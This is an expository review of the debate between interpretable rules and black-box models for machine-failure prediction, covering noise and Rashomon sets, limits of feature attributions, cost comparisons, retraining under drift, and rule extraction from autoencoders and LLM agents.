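A prediction problem is noisy if the inputs do not determine the outcome, so that one of two drives with identical readings can fail while the other keeps working. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to large Rashomon sets and, through the choices analysts make, to simpler models.

Their first step is to show that label noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, with e below one half, and each label is flipped with probability ρ, the measured error becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). The loss on a single case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is the error times one minus the error, which grows as the error approaches one half. With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.26 and the variance from 0.09 to about 0.19.

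Higher variance makes training scores a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who checks a complex model on held-out data sees it do worse than in training and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is close to the best one. Semenova and colleagues proved this larger share for decision trees, under certain assumptions about the features and leaves, and observed it for trees and linear models on 19 datasets. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees increased on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets (the sets of near-optimal models) rests mostly on experiments.

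The argument holds only if the data are noisy enough and simple functions can approximate the complex ones. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate where there is little noise, as in image recognition, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She expects simple models to match neural networks only on noisy problems. In her view, "simple" should include additive models and optimised trees as well as straight lines and greedily grown trees.

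Disk records look noisy in this sense, because some disks fail without warning and others are removed as a precaution. A raw vibration signal, with thousands of readings a second, is more like an image, since no single reading means much. Noise also depends on the model's inputs. A failure that looks random from five daily counters may be predictable from a complete event log. The Rashomon argument applies to models that use the same inputs, so it is no reason to expect a rule based on five counters to match a neural network that uses the whole log.

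### Why the holders distrust explanations

If simple models can match black boxes, an operator gives up little by using them. Rudin objects to keeping a good black box and adding explanations, because the explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation always agreed with the black box, the operator could use the explanation alone. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the operator cannot tell when. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use different features than the black box does. Brunello and colleagues also cite the limits of post-hoc explanations as a reason to learn readable formulas from the start.

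Feature attributions, a common type of explanation, give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. Two popular methods are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these methods can fail completely at the basic task of finding out how a prediction would change if one input changed.

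Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this machine and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes under study, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

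To see why the failure occurs, suppose two models estimate a drive's risk from its temperature. The baseline is 30 °C, and the drive is at 50 °C.

| Temperature | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 45 °C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 °C (this drive) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55 °C | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By completeness, temperature has an attribution of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in both models. But a 5 °C drop would lower the predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B, so an engineer who sees only this attribution cannot tell which model is running.

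Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist, because for any attribution and any behaviour near the current reading, some model in the class has both. Let p be an engineer's chance of answering correctly when the risk rises with temperature, and q the chance when the risk falls as temperature rises, each for the least favourable model. If the engineer relies only on the attribution, then p + q ≤ 1, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches with p = q = 0.5.

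A maintenance engineer who relied on an attribution could therefore draw two wrong conclusions. A positive number for temperature does not imply that a lower reading would reduce the predicted risk. A zero for a sensor that the engineer knows to be broken does not imply that the model ignores it. A rule answers both questions directly, since the limits are visible and a sensor that does not appear in the rule cannot affect it. (Neither a rule nor an attribution shows that cooling the drive would actually save it, because both describe the prediction and not the physics.)

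The theorem describes the worst case, and a trained network might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the current input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which most resemble disk records. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the usual methods give the right answer. Tree ensembles also don't exactly meet its assumptions because their outputs change in steps, but the temperature example applies equally well to such outputs.

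The best reply, from the same paper, is that an engineer who wants to know how a model reacts to a sensor can change the reading and run the model again. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features with no false positives and over 90% sensitivity. A disk-failure predictor can do that many runs quickly. As another remedy, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing a prediction to groups of features instead of single ones. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to act on SHAP values alone, but a weaker reason to give up black-box models.

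Advocates of rules also point out that an explanation describes only one of many equally good models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. Rules have this problem too, since repeated genetic searches can return different formulas. A readable rule therefore doesn't prove what causes failures, but it does show exactly what the chosen model does.

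*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that even interpretable models need explanations. For instance, a path through a decision tree may include a comparison that made no difference to the result, and a technician cannot see this without checking the other branches.

### Arguments specific to failure detection

A technician who receives an alarm from a plant with 52 variables has to decide where to look. A rule shows which measurements crossed which limits. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) criticize common explanations of black boxes for giving the reasons behind a prediction but no practical advice on what to do next. Rules only partly solve this problem. The learned engine rule with a core-speed limit of about 8,176 rpm gives a mechanic a number to check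 but doesn't identify the part to inspect, and an attribution might have pointed to core speed as well. Locating the fault hardly matters for disks, because the technician replaces the whole drive whatever the cause.

Rules can also expose errors in the data. If an installer swapped the labels of a compressor's inlet and outlet temperatures, a learned rule might contain "inlet temperature ≥ 110 °C", which an engineer would recognise as far too hot for air entering from the room. A rule can also reveal a data leak, where the inputs give away the label. On Backblaze's disks, for example, a learned rule "errors > 0" should make an engineer suspect that it has captured the company's replacement policy. A neural network could learn the same pattern and score well without making it visible.

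Rudin's example of hidden cues is a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared in the image and indicated the type of machine. She adds that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem, so the example supports looking inside a model but does not favour rules in particular.

Experts can edit a set of rules and know in advance what kind of change to expect. In a pool like Brunello and colleagues', deleting a formula can remove or delay alarms but never create a new one, and adding a formula can never suppress an existing alarm. Retraining a network to forget one pattern offers no such guarantee. But Brunello and colleagues say only that experts can "in principle" edit the pool, and an expert who deletes an odd-looking formula may lose real detections. An operator can also easily add alarms to a black box by running handwritten rules alongside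 it, but removing a bad pattern from the network is still hard.

Rudin and colleagues suggest that experts choose among good models instead of editing a single one. Their program TreeFARMS lists all the sparse decision trees that score within a given tolerance of the best score. An expert can then keep, for example, only the trees in which more errors never lower the predicted risk. For one criminal-justice dataset, the list had 1,365 trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds almost all such trees with far less time and memory. Because the trees score about equally well, the choice depends on the expert's judgement, and the data at hand can do little to correct a mistake.

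The last operational argument is that a rule can run on a controller, the small computer that operates a machine. The classical way to monitor a temporal formula is to build an automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Brunello and colleagues prove that their formulas can be monitored without one. A monitor can check the readings so far in time proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. For the disk formula, it needs only two comparisons per reading if it stores the highest error count so far.

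An ensemble of 500 trees with six levels each makes up to 3,000 comparisons per reading. That is trivial for a disk with one reading a day, but 10,000 vibration readings a second would require up to 30 million comparisons a second. Explaining the predictions takes more computation, and Garouani and colleagues report that standard tools such as SHAP scale poorly to large amounts of data. However, an operator only has to explain the alarms, which should be rare.

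A rule also uses fewer sensors, so it is less likely to receive a bad reading. Rudin makes a similar point about a criminal-risk score with more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of the inputs, more than half of the forms contain an error. If each sensor in a plant independently has a 1% chance of giving a bad reading, a model with 52 inputs receives at least one bad reading about 41% of the time, and a rule with two inputs does about 2% of the time. But the larger model may compensate for one bad reading with the other 51, while the rule may miss the failure or raise a false alarm.

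## The case for keeping neural networks and tree ensembles

Every breakdown that a rule misses but a black box would have caught costs the operator money. Across a large fleet, these losses can exceed anything the operator gains from being able to read the model. Supporters of black boxes also argue that short formulas lose accuracy for identifiable technical reasons, that an automated pipeline keeps up better with changing machines, and that post-hoc explanations recover most of what a readable model would have shown.

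### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

In *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of errors made by several failure predictors for computer-controlled machine tools. They assumed that a breakdown costs $25,000, a planned repair $5,000 and a false alarm $500. They tuned each model below on 8,000 machines and tested it on 2,000 others, 66 of which failed. The figures are averages over five random splits.

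| Predictor | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 | $1,650,000 |
| Decision tree with at most five levels | 6 | 229 | $576,900 |
| Causal model | 6 | 193 | $554,900 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6 | 138 | $510,900 |
| Random forest | 2 | 207 | $481,500 |

The random forest costs $95,400 less than the single tree, or about $48 less per machine. Most of the saving comes from catching about four more failures, since each catch replaces a $25,000 breakdown with a $5,000 repair. Dhande and colleagues treat these as annual costs, so an operator with 100,000 such machines would spend about $4.8 million more a year if it chose the single tree because its engineers can read it.

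The result depends heavily on the prices. If a breakdown cost only $1,000 more than a planned repair, the same error counts would make the forest worth less than $8 per machine. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a formula for comparing predictors at any prices. Let κ be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. With recall R and precision P, the expected cost per failure, measured in misses, is

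C(κ) = κR(1 − P)/P + (1 − R).

Suppose a rule has a recall and precision of 0.8, while a black box has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6. If a false alarm costs κ times as much as a miss, then the cost per actual failure, in units of one miss, is 0.2κ + 0.2 for the rule and 0.6κ + 0.1 for the black box. The black box is therefore cheaper whenever a false alarm costs less than a quarter as much as a miss. This calculation ignores how early the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms add to the cost.

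The machine-tool data are synthetic, and the program that generated them used mostly simple threshold rules. A readable model could have done very well on them, so the tree's losses probably reflect how Dhande and colleagues grew it more than the limits of readable models in general. Readable models can also save money by showing why a machine is failing. Their causal model combines four known failure mechanisms, such as overheating, and reports the most likely one with each alarm. In one test split it correctly identified every heat, power and overstrain failure. It cost $73,400 more than the forest, so it would break even if knowing the cause saved about $1,200 per detected failure. However, Dhande and colleagues, who work at Causify AI, gave the model the right mechanisms in advance.

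On a real fleet, the gain from a black box can be modest. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) trained boosted trees on records from Scania trucks to sort them into five classes, from healthy to about to fail. The penalty was 7 to 10 points for an unnecessary alarm on a healthy truck and 200 to 500 for calling a deteriorating truck healthy. On 5,045 test trucks, their chosen model's penalties totalled 37,733 points. Labelling every truck as about to fail would have totalled 49,671, the same as an earlier boosted-tree model.

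The new model saved about a quarter compared with the crudest policy, but it still labelled 60% of the trucks as about to fail. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn prediction into a kind of routine preventive maintenance. They did not test a short rule. To match their model, such a rule would mainly have to identify the safest third of the fleet equally well.

### Patterns that do not fit in a short formula

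A fault can slightly shift many measurements without pushing any of them past a sensible limit. Suppose it shifts each of 50 sensors by 0.3 standard deviations, and the sensors have independent, normally distributed noise. A single sensor then ranks a faulty machine above a healthy one with a probability of 0.58, which is little better than chance. Summing three sensors raises the probability to 0.64, and summing all 50 raises it to 0.93, so a formula that uses only three sensors would miss most of the evidence.

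Setting a separate limit for every sensor does not solve this problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a facility with 100,000 sensor channels, each compared with a limit once a second, or 8.64 billion comparisons a day in total. To keep random false alarms to one every ten days, each limit must be about 6.8 standard deviations from the normal value, where it may miss a slowly developing fault. The paper recommends combining evidence across signals and over time. A weighted sum does this without a black box, and Rudin counts additive models as interpretable, but a technician cannot check a sum with 50 terms at a glance.

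Black-box models can also miss faint evidence. Dimidov and colleagues found that their model relied on a mixture of features with no dominant pattern for the three intermediate classes of truck. It correctly classified only one of the 82 test trucks in these classes.

Rules also have difficulty with interactions between variables. In the machine-tool data, a tool fails from overstrain when its wear multiplied by the torque exceeds a limit, so a more worn tool fails at a lower torque. Rules that set separate limits on wear and torque have to approximate this curved boundary in steps, and every step adds conditions. A forest makes the same kind of approximation with hundreds of trees. If an engineer supplies the product of wear and torque as an input, a rule needs only one comparison, so the forest's advantage is greatest where nobody knows which quantity to calculate.

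A neural network can learn features directly from a raw signal, in which no single reading means much, whereas a rule needs somebody to choose the features first. For a vibration signal, an engineer might choose the root mean square, which measures the signal's overall strength, or the kurtosis, which is high when the signal contains sharp spikes. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, expect rule sets and decision trees to be less accurate on complex problems but competitive on simpler ones. A problem with only a handful of daily disk counters is closer to the simpler kind.

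Text from system logs also lacks ready-made measurements, but language models have made rules more practical for logs. In *CodeAD* (2025), a language model compares normal and abnormal stretches of a log and writes detection rules as short Python functions. Engineers can read these functions, and the functions check new log entries without the language model.

### When a yes or no is not enough

Most black boxes produce a score, which an operator can convert into a decision according to current prices. If a machine will fail with probability p, ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is worthwhile when

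p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*From Data to Decision* (2025) uses this threshold for failures in optical networks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for cybersecurity alerts. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At the machine-tool prices, a miss costs $20,000 more than a planned repair, so an alarm is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is above about 2.4%.

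An operator can change a model's alarm threshold without retraining it when the relative harm of false alarms and missed failures changes. *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.1 for predicting overload in data centres, because pausing background jobs does little harm compared with an outage. At that threshold, the model catches 91.4% of overloads, and just over half of its alarms are correct. A rule with one fixed limit cannot be adjusted this way, so an operator may have to learn a new rule each time the relative harm changes.

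Scores also help when staff cannot respond to every alarm. If a rule flags 60 disks and technicians have time to replace only 20, they cannot use its yes-or-no output to decide which to replace first. *Reproduction Research of FSA-Benchmark* (2025) describes a boosted-tree model that ranks disks by their estimated probability of a fault.

Readable models can produce scores too. A small decision tree gives a failure probability at each leaf, and an STL formula gives a robustness value, which is a margin rather than a probability. A black box's score may not be a true probability either. In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) follow the common practice of training disk predictors on ten healthy examples for every failure, although failures make up only about 0.1% of the original data. If the model learns the risks in this sample accurately, a score of 0.5 means a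 real risk of about 1%, so an operator has to convert the scores before applying the cost formula.

### Keeping up with changing machines

A predictor can become less accurate when the machines or their use change after training, a problem called concept drift. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) lists new workloads and software or hardware updates among the causes. In the truck data, an update to the engine's control software could permanently lower a counter that should only rise. A rule that triggers an alarm when this counter reaches a fixed limit would then trigger it too late.

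Black-box models are arguably easier to maintain, because a pipeline can retrain them on new records every month, while experts must find and revise each outdated rule. Hamilton and Ali report that rule systems written by experts produce many false alarms and need continuing supervision and manual tuning. *Argos* (2025) describes cloud engineers adding monitoring rules by hand, such as one that checks whether all graphics processors have run at full load for more than 15 minutes.

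Retraining can use very little energy. When Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues retrained a random forest on Backblaze data every month for six months, training used about 6.3 kilojoules, or less than two watt-hours. Deciding when to retrain was harder. They tried detectors that compare the distributions of old and new inputs and trigger retraining when these differ. On job records from Alibaba's data centres, one detector found no change, so its model was not retrained and had an AUC at least 4% below the others. On Google's records, two detectors triggered retraining so often that they used more energy than a fixed schedule.

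Human review may also limit how fast an automated pipeline can work. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) studied models at the bank ING that forecast processor and memory use on eight machines. Compared with monthly retraining, retraining only after detected drift cut the number of retrainings by at least half. The error stayed within 7% of the monthly figure for 15 of the 16 forecasts and was 19% higher for the other. The bank did not retrain as soon as drift appeared, because a data scientist had to check each new model before it went into service. Forecasting capacity is a different task from predicting failures, but a new failure predictor needs similar checks.

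Defenders of rules reply that a program can relearn a rule as automatically as a neural network. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this for simple models in general. The team trained logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests and neural networks on 36 months of Backblaze disk records and shorter records from Google and Alibaba. They retrained each model after every period and kept the old versions. One reuse method tested the old models on recent labelled data and chose the best for the next period. On the disk data, a variant of this method beat monthly retraining for single trees and logistic regression, which suggests that old models, including simple ones, can become useful again. None of the reuse methods beat retraining on the Alibaba data, which cover only eight weeks.

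Language models can further reduce the work of revising rules. *Argos* and *CodeAD* both describe systems that generate readable rules automatically. But the operator loses much of the benefit of readability unless engineers review every new rule, and with that review the process is no longer fully automatic. The review can be quick when only a limit has changed, for example from 20 errors to 35.

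Rules also have an advantage right after a known change. If new firmware counts errors in a different unit, an engineer can correct the rule's limit the same day. Unless someone converts the old data, a model can't be retrained until enough failures have occurred under the new firmware, which could take months on a reliable fleet.

### How much of a black box its explanations keep

An operator who keeps a black-box model may still want to know how it uses its inputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) proposes a test of post-hoc explanations, based on the idea that an accurate explanation should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's predictions without running it.

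They trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 public datasets, using 20 random splits of each. From each explanation they obtained one curve per feature. A partial dependence curve, for example, gives the model's average prediction when every case in the data receives the same value of one feature. For SHAP, they averaged the attributions of cases with similar feature values. They then added up the curves to make a new predictor:

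g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ).

Only the constant is fitted, so the predictor's accuracy has to come from the explanation. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve. The rebuilt predictions then matched the black box's predictions less closely than a constant guess.

The table shows how well each predictor ranked new cases from the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, averaged over those datasets and the four types of black box.

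| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results tend to count against Rudin's position, because the black box has the highest accuracy and its SHAP explanations carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the best additive model. They also prove that, when the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. They acknowledge that the debate also depends on matters such as auditing and the right to contest a decision, which their score does not measure.

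However, the black box only slightly outperforms the directly fitted model, and even the linear model achieves 92% of the black box's advantage over chance. The SHAP predictor's high score may therefore mainly reflect how well simple models do on these tasks. The score also measures how well the SHAP predictor predicts outcomes, rather than how well it describes the black box. It reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs, so the explanation left out a substantial part of what the model did.

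Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining accuracy gap to interactions between features, which no sum of separate curves can express. This gives defenders of rules a strong reply, because the explanations omit the interactions that make the black box more accurate. An engineer could read every curve and still not know why the black box caught a failure that an additive model missed. The directly fitted additive model is slightly more accurate than any of the rebuilt predictors, and its curves describe its predictions exactly.

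The results may not carry over to machines. The datasets cover subjects such as wine quality, spam and diabetes, and none contains machine failures or sensor histories. In the yes-or-no datasets, 14% to 44% of cases are positive, compared with 0.05% of the disk records that Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues used. With failures that rare, an AUC difference of 0.017 could correspond to a large or a negligible difference in false alarms. The study's interpretable model is a set of smooth curves, as many as 57 for the spam data, so a short temporal formula might lose more or less accuracy than it did.

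An operator could run the same test on its own fleet. If the predictor rebuilt from the explanations detects failures as well as the black box, the operator can trust the curves as a summary of the useful patterns. But it then has little reason to keep the black box, since an additive model fitted directly to the data would probably do just as well.

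## The case for using black boxes to find the rules

Engineers can use a black box to help find rules. Some keep the black box in service and learn rules that explain its alarms. Others use it only during development, to write rules that then run without it. Hamilton and Ali favour such combinations, arguing that rules turn patterns inside a black box into knowledge that engineers can inspect, maintain and reuse on other machines. The two approaches have different weaknesses, because a rule that explains an alarm has to describe that alarm correctly, whereas a rule that replaces the black box only has to be right about the machine.

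### Explaining the alarms on the Porto metro

Each train on the Porto metro depends on an air production unit, a compressor system that opens the doors and adjusts the train's height at the platform. There is no backup, so the train stops when the unit fails. Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, studied six months of data from one unit with 16 sensors. They wanted explanations because the workshop can't work out what to repair from an alarm alone. In one case they describe, mechanics replaced the wrong part after a compressor alarm, and the train was back within hours with the same problem.

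Their system runs two models side by side. An autoencoder trained on normal operation processes one compressor cycle at a time, from one filling of the air tanks to the next. It raises an alarm when its reconstruction error stays high over several cycles. The second model, AMRules (Adaptive Model Rules), learns rules that predict this error from the same inputs. A typical rule has the form "if these readings lie in these ranges, the error is about 2.3", where 2.3 is the average error in the cycles the rule covers.

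Since nearly all cycles are normal, AMRules by itself learned four rules, none of which predicted an error above the alarm threshold of 2.57. Gama and colleagues therefore made unusual cycles count more. A cycle with error y enters the training K times, where

K = |y − average error| / standard deviation, rounded up.

With this change the program learned six rules, and a third of them predicted errors above the threshold.

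In March 2022, a faulty control valve caused the unit to open its escape valves while the compressor was trying to fill the tanks. The autoencoder raised an alarm, and the matching rule's only condition was a high escape-valve reading during filling. A SHAP diagram of the same kind of alarm showed contributions from many features. Gama and colleagues report that the rules pointed to the right cause in all three failures they examined, including an oil leak that gave the driver no warning and ended with a seized motor.

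Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, considered the AMRules explanations too complicated, partly because the rules had to predict the exact size of the reconstruction error. They replaced this target with a yes-or-no label for whether the autoencoder classified a stretch of data as part of a failure. They also replaced the inputs with the minimum, maximum, mean and variance of each sensor's readings over 30 minutes.

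Their autoencoder evaluates a new 30-minute window every five minutes. A window is abnormal if its error is more than three times the 99th percentile of errors on normal data. To ignore brief disturbances, the program smooths these verdicts:

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + 0.15 × (yₜ − zₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is 1 for an abnormal window and 0 for a normal one. It raises an alarm when z exceeds 0.5, which takes five abnormal windows in a row if z starts at zero. As z rises past a lower warning level, the program begins to collect windows as examples of failure, and it keeps the other windows as normal examples. Once the alarm sounds, it trains decision trees that separate the two groups perfectly and turns their paths into rules.

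The test data, from June and July 2022, contain an air leak and an oil leak. The autoencoder caught both without a false alarm. Its alarm came 2 hours 43 minutes before the train's own low-pressure warning for the air leak, and more than two days before it for the oil leak. A single rule covered both failures:

maximum air flow in the last 30 minutes > 9.58 m³/h.

This rule matched every window that the autoencoder had assigned to a failure and no others. Jakobs and colleagues, who used the black box to find the rule, conclude that early detection on trains with this sensor does not require deep learning.

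But flow meters are expensive, and not every train can have one, so Jakobs and colleagues removed the flow readings from the rule learner's inputs. The new rule for the air leak was an oil temperature above 72.16 °C. This is physically plausible, because a leak keeps the compressor working constantly, which heats the oil. For the oil leak, the main condition was a compressor pressure above 10.61 bar. A further condition on motor current served only to classify one window out of more than 53,000.

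The autoencoder used the flow meter to produce the labels, and early experiments without that sensor were much less successful. An operator could fit a flow meter to one train, learn rules there that use only cheap sensors, and run those rules on the rest of the fleet. Jakobs and colleagues did not test the rules on other trains.

Two failures are also very little evidence. A rule that catches only 22% of such failures would still catch both about 5% of the time, so a poor rule could get a perfect score. With around 60 summaries to choose from, a program can easily find one that happens to separate two events from the rest of the summer. Jakobs and colleagues had no separate failures for choosing the smoothing factor or the alarm limit. They acknowledge that a flow limit of 9.59 would have worked as well as 9.58, so the limit does not show the flow at which a part begins to fail.

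### The fidelity objection

A rule learned from a black box's alarms describes the alarms, which may not correspond to faults. Suppose the autoencoder raises a false alarm on the first hot day of summer. The tree learner would treat that day's windows as a failure and might return the rule "oil temperature > 75 °C". This rule would explain the alarm clearly and accurately, and might help the mechanic dismiss it, but its perfect match with the autoencoder's output would not be evidence of a leak.

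A rule can also fail to explain the alarm. In all three examples that Gama and colleagues show, the rule predicted a reconstruction error too low to trigger the alarm.

| Failure | Actual error | Error predicted by the rule | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak, February | 3.83 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| Control valve, March | 2.82 | 1.52 | 2.57 |
| Oil leak, May | 2.74 | 1.61 | 2.57 |

A rule predicts the average error of the cycles it covers, so each of these rules must also cover cycles with errors well below the threshold. The escape valve rule directed mechanics to the right part, but its condition alone cannot explain the alarm.

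Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, measured how much of a neural network's accuracy remains when rules imitate it. They first trained a small network on medical records, rather than machine data, to predict breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes. A genetic algorithm then evolved sets of rules, scored by how often they gave the same answer as the network. Some runs also rewarded rule sets with fewer conditions.

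Without the second goal, brevity, the rule sets were hardly readable. In one heart-disease experiment, they averaged 132 conditions and had an accuracy of 0.900. Rewarding brevity cut the average to seven conditions and lowered accuracy only to 0.893, compared with 0.888 for the network. In one breast-cancer experiment, the network classified every test case correctly, while rule sets averaging 1.5 conditions reached an accuracy of 0.947.

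Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the patient records. When both methods rewarded brevity, the rules that imitated the network were more accurate than the rules learned from the records in eight of 18 comparisons and less accurate in the other ten. An operator with labelled failures therefore has little reason to expect that copying a network will produce better short rules than learning from the failures. The network is more useful if the labels or the original data are missing.

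The fidelity objection applies again, however, when data are missing. In another experiment, the genetic algorithm had no patient records, so Kodavanti and colleagues generated random inputs and labelled them with the network's outputs. Accuracy on the heart-disease task above fell from 0.900 to 0.835. They attribute such losses to the rules copying the network's unreliable outputs in regions where its training data included few real patients. Random inputs for a compressor would cause the same problem, since they would include states that never occur, such as a stopped motor with rising pressure.

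### Language models that write rules

An operator can avoid the fidelity objection by testing the rules against recorded failures and then removing the black box. A rule then does not have to agree with the model that produced it, as long as it detects the failures.

*Argos* describes a system of this kind from Microsoft Research and two universities. A large language model takes measurements from cloud services, such as processor load, with past incidents marked, and writes Python functions that label each new reading normal or abnormal. Unlike genetic programming of formulas, this search starts from a model already trained on a lot of code and many descriptions of faults.

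Three agents, each a language model with its own instructions, divide the work. The detection agent proposes rules and explains each one in a comment before writing the code. The repair agent runs the code on dummy data and fixes any code that produces an error message. The review agent compares the new rules with the previous version on held-out data. If the new version is worse, it receives the code changes and examples that only the old version classified correctly, then revises the rules or restores the old version.

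The language model's first drafts are poor. When it wrote rules 50 times for each metric in the public KPI dataset, 4.8% of the programs had syntax errors, and the rest averaged an F1 score of only 0.129. Adding the repair and review agents multiplied the average test score by 3.8 on KPI and by 11.3 on a dataset from Yahoo, but by only 1.2 on Microsoft's internal data.

Selection improves the rules further. In each round, the detection agent proposes five candidates and the program keeps the best one, a simple case of what *Argos* calls top-k selection. After eight rounds on KPI, or 40 candidates, the average training score was 0.736. When the agent instead produced 40 candidates one after another, without selection, the score was 0.682.

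One generated rule, for a metric in the KPI dataset, raises an alarm if

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > 4,000, or each of ten consecutive readings is below 2,000 or above 15,000.

The part before the "or" detects sudden jumps, and the rest detects long periods of extreme values. An engineer could translate the whole rule into signal temporal logic. On this metric's test data, a neural detector found one of three incidents. Adding the rule raised this to two, because the condition on ten readings detected a long disturbance that the network missed. Neither detected the third incident, which was a spike.

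The table compares the F1 scores of the generated rules with those of the best neural detector for each dataset. The last column gives the scores of an aggregator that combines the rules and the detector.

| Dataset | Best neural detector | Rules alone | Rules and neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI, 19 metrics from internet companies | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Yahoo, 367 real and synthetic series | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
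| Microsoft, 20 hardware metrics | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

The aggregator uses two sets of rules. The language model learns one set from incidents that the neural detector missed, and these rules can only add alarms. It learns the other from the detector's false alarms, and these rules can only remove alarms. Combining the rules with the detector protects the operator against bad rules for individual metrics. On one KPI metric, the detector scored 0.99 and the rules alone scored 0.67. The rules alone were also worse on two other KPI metrics and on two of the four parts of the Yahoo data, but the combination was never worse than the detector.

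This protection requires the operator to keep the neural network running, and any network alarm that no rule removes still lacks a readable reason. The rules alone achieved nearly all of the average improvement, so an operator could also use only the rules for most metrics and keep the neural detector for the few where the rules do badly.

The reported scores probably overstate what an operator would get from a single run. *Argos* trains the rules five times for each metric and reports the best accuracy, while it chooses the neural detectors' settings by their training scores. If F1 scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five runs will average about 0.06 above a typical run. That would be more than the 0.027 difference on Yahoo and most of the 0.071 difference on KPI, but much less than the 0.212 difference on Microsoft's data.

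*Argos* compares its rules with neural detectors and with language models that read the measurements directly. The results show that a language model can find competitive rules cheaply. Training for 50 rounds with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, cost less than $10 for all the datasets together. *Argos* does not compare its rules with rules from a genetic search, so it does not show that a language model is the best tool for finding rules.

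### Scoring an incident that lasts

The F1 scores above depend on how *Argos* counts an incident that spans many readings. Suppose that a trace has ten readings, with one incident at readings 2–3 and another at readings 5–8. A detector flags readings 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, so it touches both incidents and also flags three normal readings. *Argos* uses this example to compare four ways of scoring:

| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
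|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Point-adjusted: one hit counts as detecting every reading in the incident | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Event-based: each incident counts once, each false reading counts once | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Overlap: each incident counts once, these false readings do not count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

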